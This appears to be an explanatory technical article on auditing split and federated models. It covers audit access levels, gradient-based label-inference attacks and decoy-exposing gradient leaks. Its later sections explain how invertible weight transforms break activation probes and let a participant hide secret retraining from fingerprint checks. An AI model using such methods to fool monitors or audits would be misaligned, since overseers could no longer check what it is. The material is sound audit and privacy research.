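# Auditing and evaluating models whose computation is partitioned across parties

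## How a model is divided between parties, and what an audit needs

A partitioned model is a machine-learning model whose training or use is divided among several parties, so that none of them sees the whole computation. Hospitals, banks and phone makers use such arrangements when the law, a lack of trust or the limits of a patient's consent prevent them from sharing data, or when a small device cannot do all the computing itself. This division makes testing harder. The developer, meaning the party that designs the model and is responsible for its behaviour, may have neither the examples nor the correct answers that a test requires. An auditor, a party outside the developer that tests the model or checks claims about it, may find that no single party can grant the access an ordinary audit requires.

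Suppose a hospital and a cloud firm want to build a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The hospital has the photographs and the doctors' diagnoses, but is not allowed to send the photographs out. The cloud firm has the processors and is the developer, meaning that it will sell the finished model and be responsible for it. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposes several ways to divide a network between medical organizations. It considers a similar situation, in which local clinics each have few retinal images and could detect a disease better by working together.

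The model is a neural network made of stacked layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The lower layers are closest to the photograph and the upper layers are closest to the diagnosis. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct answer, or label. A gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly, is then passed back down the stack, and training uses it to adjust each layer's weights. Dividing this process between parties requires deciding which numbers each party receives.

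### Federated learning and secure aggregation

In federated learning, each data holder trains a copy of the whole model. Suppose two more hospitals join the first, and the cloud firm runs a central server. *Federated Learning* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes the training cycle. The server sends every participant the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own photographs and sends back the new weights, or only the changes to them. The server combines these into one model and sends it out again. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough. In the simplest version, the server takes a weighted average: if hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* examples and returns weights *w*ₖ, the new model is *w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ. In a variant without a server,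 the participants exchange weights directly.

In this arrangement, the server and the clients all know the model's architecture and its weights at every step (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020, *Unleashing the Tiger*). The cloud firm can therefore query the model, inspect its internals and attack it as it likes. But it cannot see any of the photographs or diagnoses, so it has no direct way to tell whether one hospital labels carelessly.

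The updates themselves may reveal information about the patients, so many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server the sum of the participants' updates but no single update. Suppose hospitals A and B privately agree on a random number *r*. A sends its update plus *r*, and B sends its update minus *r*. The server adds the two messages and gets the true sum, although either message alone looks like noise. A working protocol does this for every pair of participants and every weight, and must handle participants who drop out halfway.

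This protection makes an audit harder because the server can read only the sum of the updates. It therefore cannot search individual updates for statistical outliers, a common defence against sabotage that EDPS also recommends.

### Split learning and its variants

Split learning divides a model's layers between the parties. The hospital keeps the lower layers, *f*, up to a boundary called the cut layer, and the cloud firm holds the rest, *s*. For a photograph *x*, the hospital computes *z* = *f*(*x*) and sends the firm the activations *z*, but not the photograph. The firm then computes the prediction *ŷ* = *s*(*z*). In the simplest version, the hospital also sends the label *y*, which is the diagnosis. The firm computes the loss *L*(*ŷ*, *y*), updates its own layers and returns ∂*L*/∂*z*, the gradient at the cut, which the hospital uses to update *f*.

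A model can be divided close to its input, leaving the client with only a few layers. In the experiments of *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020), the client held the first four layers of a DenseNet, an image-classification network, and the server held the rest. This arrangement appeals to hospitals with few processors because the client does less computing. Vepakomma and colleagues report that with 100 clients training on a standard set of small photographs, each client used 0.15 teraflops of computing under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. Split learning reduced traffic only when there were more clients. On a related task, it moved 6 gigabytes per client against 3 for federated learning with 100 clients, and 1.2 against 2.4 with 500. Two of that paper's four authors had invented split learning, and these figures cover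 only computing and traffic.

If the two other hospitals join, all the hospitals take turns training with the server, and each passes the weights of *f* to the next when its turn ends. The server never receives these weights. As Pasquini and colleagues describe the protocol, the clients choose the architecture, and the server works without knowing the design or weights of *f*. The firm responsible for the retina model therefore lacks part of it, unless it can infer that part from the messages it receives.

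A hospital that considers the diagnoses as sensitive as the photographs can choose a U-shaped split. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) describes a version in which the hospital runs the lowest layers and the firm runs the middle ones. The activations then return to the hospital, which runs the last layers, reads the prediction and computes the loss. The hospital ran one final layer in the DenseNet experiments and the last three layers for a U-Net, which outlines structures in an image. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version in which the client computes only the loss after the server returns its output. The labels stay private there too, but the server computes the final activation and so can see the predictions. An auditor who reads "no label sharing" in a contract should ask which version the parties built.

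Up to here every hospital has had the same kind of record about different people. Suppose instead that a pathology laboratory holds blood results for the very patients whose retinas the hospital has photographed. Training on both kinds of record is vertical federated learning, though in its mechanics it is closer to split learning. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) divides it into two phases. First the parties match their records to find the patients they share. Then each party feeds its own features through a bottom model of its own, and the party with the labels (here the hospital) combines the results, computes the loss and returns gradients to the others. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) gives the joint model for parties A and B as

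*g*(*x*ᴬ; *x*ᴮ) = *h*ᴬ( *f*ᴬ(*x*ᴬ) ⊕ *f*ᴮ(*x*ᴮ) ),

where *f*ᴬ and *f*ᴮ are the bottom models, ⊕ joins their outputs, and *h*ᴬ is the top model, which only the label holder has. In the layout that Vepakomma and colleagues drew for radiology and pathology centres, a separate server holds the top layers instead, and our cloud firm could play that part. Either way, one test patient needs two halves of a record from two organisations.

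The model can also be split across a longer chain. In what Vepakomma and colleagues call a multi-hop configuration, each client runs a few layers and passes its activations to the next client, and the last client passes them to a server that runs the remaining layers. They compare this to Tor, the network that relays internet traffic through several machines. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists multi-hop among the less common variants and describes another in which several servers divide the upper layers because no single server can handle them all. Participants in the middle of the chain see the activations passed up it and, during training, the gradients passed back down, but they don't see the photographs or the diagnoses.

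Finally, the model may stay divided after training. (It need not after ordinary federated learning, since each hospital has a complete copy and can run it alone.) A clinic's handheld camera might run the lower layers and send the activations to the cloud firm, which returns a diagnosis. If the camera also runs the last layers, it shows the nurse an answer that the firm never sees. In both cases there is no label when the nurse takes the photograph, so nobody can compute a loss until the hospital records what disease the patient had and someone matches that record to the model's answer.

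Who holds what in the retina case:

| Arrangement | Inputs | Labels | Lower layers | Upper layers | Loss | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Each hospital, its own | Each hospital, its own | All hospitals and the server | All hospitals and the server | Each hospital, on its own data | Each hospital |
| Split learning, shared labels | Hospital | Hospital and cloud firm | Hospital | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | Cloud firm, and the hospital if the firm returns them |
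| U-shaped split | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Cloud firm (middle), hospital (last) | Hospital | Hospital |
| Different features of the same people | Hospital (photographs), laboratory (blood results) | Hospital | Each party, for its own features | Hospital, or a separate server | Whoever has the top model and the labels | Whoever has the top model |
| Pipeline of many participants | First participant | First and last participants | First and middle participants | Last participant, or several servers | Last participant | Last participant |
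| Device and server, in use | Device | Nobody at the time | Device | Server, or server and device | Nobody | Server and device, or device alone |

### What each audit task must observe

Measuring accuracy on real data requires comparing the model's outputs with the true labels for patients like those the model will serve. In the U-shaped split, only the hospital can do this. The cloud firm must trust the accuracy figure the hospital reports, even though the hospital may have reasons to report a high one.

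Checking the labels requires the photograph, the recorded diagnosis and a second opinion from another doctor. EDPS points out that when the data sit in several places, nobody can compare sources or inspect the training data as a whole, and a source's credibility is hard to judge. The guide lists substitutes: the server can request summary statistics of each local data set, test whether the central model improves when it includes one hospital's update, or measure how far a round of training moved the weights. The last measure is unreliable because researchers disagree on whether a large movement is a good sign when the hospitals' patients differ. These checks are all indirect, and a hospital that consistently makes the same mistake might pass them.

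A fairness audit also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and that information may be missing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the audit must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the city's rules bar the use of inferred data. The analysis therefore leaves out people whose group was not recorded. When a model is trained on different features of the same people, held by different parties, the laboratory might know the patients' ethnicity while the hospital knows the model's answers, and neither could run the comparison alone.

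An audit for privacy leakage has to examine the updates, activations and gradients that other parties receive, as well as the finished model. It also needs some of the real training examples, because an attempt to reconstruct a photograph proves little until the result is compared with the original. To detect tampering, the auditor must be able to tell the participants' contributions apart. EDPS distinguishes data poisoning, where a participant feeds false examples into training, from model poisoning, where someone alters the update itself, either on the device or on its way to the server. Split training is no safer from tampering; Shabbir and colleagues find that it lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of the training process.

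In a safety test, the auditor chooses the inputs. For the retina model, these might be photographs slightly distorted to make the model classify a diseased eye as healthy. For a language model, they might be requests for help with a weapon. The auditor needs to be able to run these inputs through the whole model and see the outputs. More thorough tests also require access to the intermediate computations.

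An auditor also needs to know whether the model it tested is the one in use. This problem arises even with an undivided model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer may change a model so much in the weeks before release that the evaluators' version no longer matches the released one. When a model is split, any party can cause this mismatch. If the hospital retrains its four layers after the audit, the diagnoses may change even though the cloud firm's weights have not. The auditor would need to record the state of every part at the time of the test and then show that later answers came from those same parts.

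### How much access is enough

Auditors of undivided models have argued for some years over how much access developers should give them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses. Outside-the-box access covers related material such as training data, source code and the developer's internal test results.

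Their argument is based on what each level of access allows an auditor to do. Queries are enough for running test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks transferred from another model, and trial-and-error searches. Gradient-based attacks need gradients to calculate the change to an input that would most mislead the model. Latent-space attacks, which directly alter the activations inside the network, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the network's internal computation, both need weights and activations. An auditor has to fine-tune the model to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

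A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier succeeds, that is better evidence that the model will not treat users differently based on their politics. Casper and colleagues concede that black-box attacks on language models are sometimes competitive, that interpretability tools are imperfect, and that full access does not guarantee a good audit. Their paper reviews other people's experiments and does not run the same audit at two levels of access to count what the auditor misses with less access.

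The retina model shows how these requirements fall when the layers lie in different hands. A gradient-based attack needs the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, and by the chain rule this is

∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*f*/∂*x*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*z*.

The cloud firm computes the factor on the right and already sends it to the hospital at every training step. The hospital can supply the other factor. An auditor at the hospital could therefore mount the attack without seeing the firm's weights, as long as the firm keeps running the backward pass during the audit. In a U-shaped split, the hospital also computes the loss, so the auditor could aim the attack at whatever failure seemed most worrying. An auditor at the cloud firm has no pixels to adjust. They could attack the activations at the cut layer, which is a latent-space attack, but would not know whether any real photograph produces such activations.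 Explaining the whole network would require both parties' weights, and fine-tuning it would require both parties to take part.

Developers object that an auditor with this much access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A developer can offer a programming interface through which auditors run white-box tests while the weights stay on its servers, which they call de facto white-box access. Auditors can write their tests against a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. They can also work on site in a secure room. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors and sends them into nuclear facilities. The remaining safeguards are confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, both long familiar in financial auditing. The interface is the least developed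 of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that some harmless-looking quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, may let an auditor rebuild the weights, and they call the design of a secure and flexible interface an open research problem. The mock-model procedure looks best suited to a partitioned model, because a data holder could run the finished test on its own premises. But all of these safeguards rely on a host that has the whole model on its machines, and a split model has no such host.

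Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that evidence from the trained model is worth more than evidence from its ingredients, because the same training data or architecture can yield models that behave very differently. Queries disclose little of the developer's property, cost little, and still work when the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests miss some things, including the developers' intentions and practices. They propose treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which means fixing the claim and the tolerable error rates, then working out what further evidence the test requires. They disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the title *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* suggests, since neither side thinks queries always suffice. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for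 close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur consider access to the entire learning pipeline often unnecessary. Their warning about ingredients matters a good deal for a partitioned model, because an auditor may get only a hospital's data or a firm's middle layers.

Practice has moved a little since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-release tests by the American and British government institutes, and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, as cases of deeper access, but still describes grey- and white-box access as highly limited. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, have turned the levels into a three-step scale for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They match the steps to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with black-box access and minimal information for what the code calls best practice, grey-box access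 for the state of the art, and white-box access for more innovative processes. They count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper counted it as white-box, so it is better for an audit contract to name the quantities that the auditor will see. The contract would also have to name who supplies them, because all these scales grade what one company agrees to open. In a U-shaped split, the cloud firm could agree to the highest grade and have only its middle layers to show. Pasquini and colleagues note that a split-learning server cannot even query the clients' part of the network. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the least an auditor should have, and for the retina model the hospital would have to grant it.

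## Theory: what each party can work out from its own part

The parties to an audit contract can only promise numbers that at least one of them has, and the messages they exchange determine who has which. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the pathology laboratory has all the inputs (the blood results) and runs the lower layers *f*, while the hospital that treats the same patients has the diagnoses and runs the upper layers, here called *h*. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analyses this arrangement with an example from advertising, where a media platform knows what its users viewed and an advertiser knows which of them bought the product.

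### The messages of one step

Before training, the two parties match their records, so both know which patient each row of numbers belongs to. A training step then runs as follows.

1. The laboratory chooses a batch of patients, computes the activations *z* = *f*(*x*) for each and sends them to the hospital, one row per patient.
2. The hospital runs *h* on each row, compares the prediction with the diagnosis and computes the loss *L*.
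3. The hospital updates *h* and sends back the gradient at the cut, ∂*L*/∂*z*, again one row per patient.
4. The laboratory uses these rows to update *f*.

One organisation sends activations and the other sends back gradients. The diagnoses never leave the hospital, but the loss, and therefore the gradients, are computed from them. The messages can be large. In an experiment on photographs of skin lesions, Li and colleagues cut the network at a point where each photograph produced 1,600 activations, so 1,600 numbers went out and 1,600 came back.

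When the finished model is in use, the laboratory sends the hospital the activations for a new patient, and the hospital computes the prediction. Without a diagnosis there is no loss to compute, so the hospital sends nothing back except perhaps the prediction.

The retina model follows the same pattern with more messages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) break the training of split language models into numbered steps in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. They find that a U-shaped split doubles the traffic of a two-part split, because activations and gradients each cross the network twice.

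| Arrangement | Messages in one training step | Messages for one answer in use |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory has inputs, hospital has labels | Laboratory to hospital: activations. Hospital to laboratory: gradient | Laboratory to hospital: activations |
| Hospital shares labels with the cloud firm | Hospital to firm: activations and labels. Firm to hospital: gradient | Hospital to firm: activations. Firm to hospital: the answer, if the firm returns it |
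| U-shaped split | Hospital to firm: activations. Firm to hospital: output of the middle layers. Hospital to firm: gradient for that output. Firm to hospital: gradient for the first activations | Hospital to firm: activations. Firm to hospital: output of the middle layers |

The third message of the U-shaped training step is a gradient, which is easy to overlook because it travels away from the data holder. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, describe a system whose privacy test covered the outgoing activations but missed a leak in this gradient.

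In a language model, unlike the retina model, the training label at each position is the next piece of the same text. A hospital that sends labels to the cloud firm therefore sends the text itself, which is why Liu and colleagues consider it essential to compute the loss on the data holder's side. Labels can also be available after training, because anyone with a finished document can measure how well the model predicts it, although this is weak evidence of whether the model's own answers are correct.

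### How a returned gradient leaks a label

The hospital keeps the diagnoses to itself, but the gradient it returns depends on them. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the upper layers produce a single number called the logit, ℓ = *h*(*z*), and the model converts it into a probability of disease, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). The label *y* is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. The usual loss is

*L* = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

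Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *y*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the slope of *p* with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two leaves *p* − *y*. By the chain rule, the gradient that the laboratory receives is

*g* = ∂*L*/∂*z* = (*p* − *y*) ∇*h*(*z*),

where ∇*h*(*z*) lists how much the logit would change if each activation changed slightly. This list depends on the patient's activations and on the hospital's weights, but not on the diagnosis. The label enters only through the factor *p* − *y*, and because *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor is negative for every diseased patient and positive for every healthy one.

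Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of disease. The factor is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the patient has the disease and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 if not. With ∇*h*(*z*) = (2, 1), the laboratory receives (−0.2, −0.1) in the first case and (1.8, 0.9) in the second. The two rows point in opposite directions, and the second is nine times as long.

The laboratory knows neither *p* nor ∇*h*(*z*), so it cannot solve for *y* directly. Li and colleagues give two other ways to infer it. The first uses the length of the gradient. When a disease is rare or hard to recognise, the model tends to be less sure about diseased patients than about healthy ones, so *p* − *y* is further from zero for diseased patients and their gradients are longer. The second uses the gradient's direction. In the models they trained, the lists ∇*h*(*z*) for any two examples always pointed within 90 degrees of each other. The gradients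 therefore point roughly the same way for two patients with the same diagnosis and roughly opposite ways for two with different diagnoses.

A laboratory that knows only that the disease is uncommon can infer the patients' labels by counting how many other gradients in the batch agree in direction with each patient's. If three patients in a batch of ten have the disease, each diseased patient's gradient agrees with two of the other nine, and each healthy patient's agrees with six. The laboratory can then label the patients with six matches healthy and those with two diseased.

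With more than two classes, the single factor becomes a list of the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class. If a model gives three diseases the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the patient has the second, the list is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the only negative entry marks the diagnosis. A party at the cut layer receives this list only after the weights above the cut have mixed its entries. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) therefore sorts the gradients into groups that point in similar directions and uses one labelled example per class to name each group. The paper also analyses the U-shaped split, where the cloud firm receives gradients from the hospital's last layers.

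### Why the leak cannot stand in for an audit

A developer without access to the labels could learn little about the model's accuracy from this leak, because the sign of the factor reveals the recorded diagnosis but not whether the model predicted it correctly. For a diseased patient, the factor is negative whether the model is right (*p* = 0.9 gives −0.1) or wrong (*p* = 0.4 gives −0.6). The wrong prediction would produce a longer gradient if everything else were equal, but the laboratory does not know the length of ∇*h*(*z*) for either patient, so it cannot tell whether a gradient is longer because of a larger error or a longer ∇*h*(*z*). It also cannot tell whether the recorded diagnosis is correct.

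The method is also unreliable. It needs outside knowledge, such as which class is rarer or one labelled example of each. The hospital can also add random noise to the gradients. Li and colleagues designed noise that, at its strongest setting, reduced both of their attacks to nearly random guessing on the skin photographs. Published results conflict even without such defences. Liu and Lyu report near-perfect label recovery from gradients on several image collections, including a standard set of handwritten digits. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports very low accuracy, sometimes below random guessing, for attacks that classify gradients on the same digits. Reading the gradient's sign still worked in their tests, but only for an attacker who receives gradients at the model's output, and mostly for yes-or-no tasks. An auditor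 could not know in advance how well the method would work on a new model.

The hospital joined on terms that keep the diagnoses in-house, so a laboratory that extracts them breaks those terms and possibly the law. An auditor could hardly base a public finding on data the hospital never agreed to release. Relying on the leak would also give the auditor a reason to want the hospital's privacy protection to fail.

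After training, the hospital sends no more gradients, so that leak has ended by the time most audits begin. Another remains, because patients with the same diagnosis often have similar activations. By clustering activations from the end of the network, Liu and Lyu recovered between 26 and 89 per cent of the labels on unseen test images, depending on the dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that this works only when the classes match obvious differences between the inputs. They retrained models on coarser labels, such as odd or even for the digits, and report that the attacks' scores fell sharply. Their scale exaggerates the fall for the digits, because it adjusts for guessing in a way that would give even a perfect attack on the odd-or-even task a score of 20 per cent. One attack scored 18.7, meaning it got about 93 per cent of the labels right. On photographs of house numbers, however,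 the clustering attack did no better than guessing.

### What predictions and sums leave open

Suppose the cloud firm can see the retina model's answers but not the diagnoses. For ten patients the model answers

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

If the true labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the model is right nine times out of ten. If every label is reversed, it is right once. The firm sees the same ten answers in both cases, so it cannot work out which score is correct from those answers alone. Such a reversal could happen in practice, since a hospital might record 1 for "healthy" where the firm assumes 1 means "diseased".

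Extra knowledge narrows the range of possible scores but doesn't determine the exact score. If the firm learns that exactly six of the ten patients have the disease, it can rule out the reversed labelling above, which has only five diseased patients. But the model's six positive answers could include all six diseased patients or as few as two of them, so the score could still be any even number from two to ten. The firm could average the model's stated probabilities to estimate its accuracy, but it would first need labels to check that patients given a probability of 0.9 really have the disease nine times in ten.

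Secure aggregation leaves a similar gap, since many different sets of updates have the same sum. Suppose two hospitals each send an update to two weights. One pair of updates is

(4, −1) + (−2, 3) = (2, 2),

and another is

(1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2).

In the first pair, the hospitals' updates point in very different directions, perhaps because one hospital labels carelessly, while in the second they agree. The server receives (2, 2) either way. For any first update, there is a second that gives the same total, and with more hospitals the individual updates can vary in even more ways without changing it. If the total looks odd, the server can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which hospital to ask.

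A limit on the size of each update would help. If no hospital may change a weight by more than 2, the update (4, −1) is forbidden, but the server needs a way to verify the limit without seeing the updates. Each hospital can also subtract its own update from the total. With only two participants, this reveals the other's update exactly, so the protocol hides each hospital's update only from the server. None of this affects tests of the combined model, which is the same whichever pair of updates produced it.

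The problem with sums arises mainly in federated learning. Li and colleagues point out that in a two-party split, the party returning the gradients cannot average or shuffle them first, because each row belongs to a particular patient and the laboratory needs it to update *f* correctly. The problem can return in hybrid systems such as split federated learning, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe in their survey. In this setup, the hospitals train their lower layers in parallel and periodically send the weights to a server that merges them. If secure aggregation protects this step, the server again sees only a total.

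### Activations have no fixed coordinates

The third limit concerns an auditor who can inspect the activations themselves. Suppose one party sends the activations (2, 5), and a second party's layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 3) and adds the results, giving 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. If the first party swaps the two activations and the second party swaps its two weights, the message becomes (5, 2), the weights become (3, 1), and the result is still 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17.

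A swap is one case of a general rule. Let *V* be the matrix of weights that produces the activations, and *U* the matrix that receives them. For any invertible matrix *T*,

(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*.

The parties can insert an invertible transformation *T* on one side of the boundary and its inverse on the other. This can change every number crossing the boundary without changing any output. So a number's position in the message, such as "the first activation", has meaning only in relation to the weights on both sides at that moment.

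### Unextractable Protocol Models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pluralis Research has built on this freedom. In the paper's setting, a large group of strangers pool their computers to train and run a language model, and each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. The group wants to charge for the use of the model and share the income. That plan fails if one member can copy the whole model. No member ever holds every stage at once, but a patient attacker could leave and rejoin under new names, copy a different stage each time, and assemble the model from the pieces.

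To prevent this, the protocol changes the weights at regular intervals. The participant holding one stage generates a random invertible matrix *T* and sends it, with its inverse, to the participant holding the next. The first replaces its last weights *V* with *VT*, the second replaces its first weights *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and both then discard *T*. The model's output is unchanged, but neighbouring stages copied in different intervals no longer fit together unless the attacker has the product of all the transforms applied in between. A participant knows the most recent transform and could use it to match copies taken one interval apart, so newcomers must wait two intervals before joining.

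The swap in the example is more complicated in real language models because their normalisation layers rescale the activations according to their overall length, which a general transform changes. Long and colleagues store an additional matrix that lets the layer compute the original length. Their models also contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. These help protect the model because they require the transforms at both ends of a stage to use the same matrix, so a stolen stage fits only with neighbouring stages taken at about the same time. Suppose an attacker has 0.1 per cent of the computers, and the model has ten stages with ten copies of each. By the paper's formulas, this attacker would almost certainly collect every stage within 1,000 intervals if the weights never changed. With the transforms, the chance of collecting a set that fits together is about 6 in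 10 trillion. The formulas assume that the protocol assigns stages at random and that most participants are honest. The design also needs a separate method for checking that participants send valid activations.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms in succession to two small open models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. With 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. Applying each transform to a high-precision copy of the weights kept on disk solved the problem.

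The paper reports that applying a transform every 30 seconds during use adds 3 per cent to delay, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to graphics memory. The figure for delay is hard to reconstruct, since the paper gives 0.05 seconds of work per transform, which is less than 0.2 per cent of 30 seconds. In training, the transforms added 1.6 per cent to time and under 1 per cent to memory. Three sizes of the older model GPT-2, trained with transforms that preserve lengths, finished within 0.01 of the loss of the same models trained without them. Transforms damaged training if they stretched the activations more than slightly.

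An attacker with a full set of mismatched stages could still try to repair the model with further training. Llama models stitched together from such stages started out no better than models with random weights, and bringing them to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. All these experiments were simulated on single machines, so the overheads on a real network may differ.

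### What the transforms do to an audit

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method hinders safety evaluations that inspect weights or activations, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They did not test any audit tools, but the effect on one common tool, the probe, can be inferred from the algebra. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a particular property, such as whether the model has recognised a request as dangerous. Suppose an auditor has trained a probe that raises an alarm when the first activation exceeds 4. An input that produces activations (2, 5) raises no alarm. After the participants apply the swap, the same input produces (5, 2) and raises the alarm, though the model's answer has not changed. The swap could also silence the alarm on an input that should trigger it.

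The auditor could retrain the probe after each transform, but this would be impractical for monitoring a model that is transformed every 30 seconds. It would be better to transform the probe along with the model's weights. If a probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights *w*, replacing *w* with *T*⁻¹*w* keeps its reading the same. In the example, the probe would switch from the first activation to the second and read 2 again. This requires a participant willing to update the probe before discarding *T*.

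An auditor who can repeat inputs can also solve for *T*, given enough varied inputs. If *X* is a table of activations for a set of test inputs before the change, and *X*′ is the table for the same inputs afterwards, then *X*′ = *XT*. The Llama model's activations are 2,048 numbers wide, so solving for *T* takes at least 2,048 independent rows. Long and colleagues discuss the same calculation as an attack and consider it impractical, because an ordinary participant is very unlikely to see the same inputs twice. It would be more practical for an auditor with permission to send repeated inputs, but that auditor would then hold the matrix that keeps stolen stages from fitting together. The method also works only while the weights are otherwise unchanged, so it can't be used to compare two moments in training.

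Multiplying the activations by *T* also multiplies their gradients by the transpose of *T*⁻¹, so an auditor's stored gradients go out of date along with the stored activations. The gradient with respect to the model's original input does not change, because the model still computes the same function. Gradient-based attacks on the whole model therefore still work, provided that every participant runs the backward pass.

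Apart from rounding, a transform does not change the model's answers, so tests by query are unaffected. It does make it harder to show that the model in use is the one that passed the test. An auditor might ask each participant for a fingerprint of its weights, a short value that changes whenever the weights do. Under this protocol, the fingerprints would change every 30 seconds while the model stayed the same, so a participant who had secretly retrained a stage could blame the difference on the latest transform. To distinguish retraining from a transform, the auditor would need evidence that each change came from a matching pair *T* and *T*⁻¹, or would have to repeat the query tests.

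The algebra doesn't establish how often these problems matter. A data holder's labels can be reversed, but only a count of real records would show how often labels are bad enough to mislead the developer. The same is true of sabotage concealed in a sum, and of operators who change their coordinates between an audit and everyday use.

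## Experiments that test privacy claims in split and federated training

Developers often justify splitting a model by claiming that the parties without the data cannot infer it from the messages they receive. To test this claim, an evaluator takes the role of one of these parties, tries to infer the data from the messages, and compares the result with guessing. A successful attack disproves the claim, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have attacked the wrong message or used too weak an attack.

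### A privacy check that missed a channel

Politis and Pappas found the gradient leak in a split version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers. A trusted node held the training text and the first and last layers. An untrusted cloud node replaced 11 of the middle layers with a much smaller module, which it trained itself. The split was U-shaped, so the trusted node computed the loss and sent the cloud a gradient.

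To disguise its activations, the trusted node compressed each row of 1,024 numbers to 64, added random noise, and applied a new secret rotation and reordering for each request. In each 80-row message, called a frame, it hid 32 rows for tokens (words or parts of words) in the current text among 48 decoys recycled from earlier training text. The original evaluators tried to read tokens from these frames and did little better than guessing, so the system passed. They did not test the gradient, which the trusted node sent without noise.

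The gradient exposed the decoys because the loss ignored them. Take a frame with two real rows and one decoy, for which the cloud returns the outputs *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃. The trusted node computes

*L* = ℓ(*o*₁) + ℓ(*o*₂),

where ℓ is the loss on one row. Changing *o*₃ has no effect on *L*, so ∂*L*/∂*o*₃ is exactly zero, whereas the gradient for a real row almost never is. The cloud can find the decoys just by looking for rows of zeros.

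Politis and Pappas trained the system nine times, each with a different random seed, and captured 4,096 frames per run. The zeros separated the real rows from the decoys without error in every frame. There are more than 10²² ways to choose 32 rows out of 80, so chance cannot explain the match.

Knowing which rows are real does not by itself reveal any words. A probe trained to name each token from its gradient measured how much text the cloud could read. It beat always guessing the most common token, which is right 5 to 6 per cent of the time, by 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points, or roughly one extra token in a hundred. With shuffled labels, the difference stayed within 0.08 points of zero, so the scoring method did not create the probe's advantage. The probe recovered no rare tokens. Most of the readable content seems to have been in the activations, since a probe given only those, with the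 real rows already picked out, gained 0.50 to 0.87 points. That comparison had no shuffled control.

Nobody would have deployed this version of the system, because its defences raised the model's loss on new text by 0.92 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The limit was 0.35 nats. The test was therefore repeated with only four layers delegated to the cloud, using three new seeds on each of two text collections. All six runs passed the quality check and the original privacy check, but all six failed the same privacy check when the probe received the activations and the gradient together, as the cloud does.

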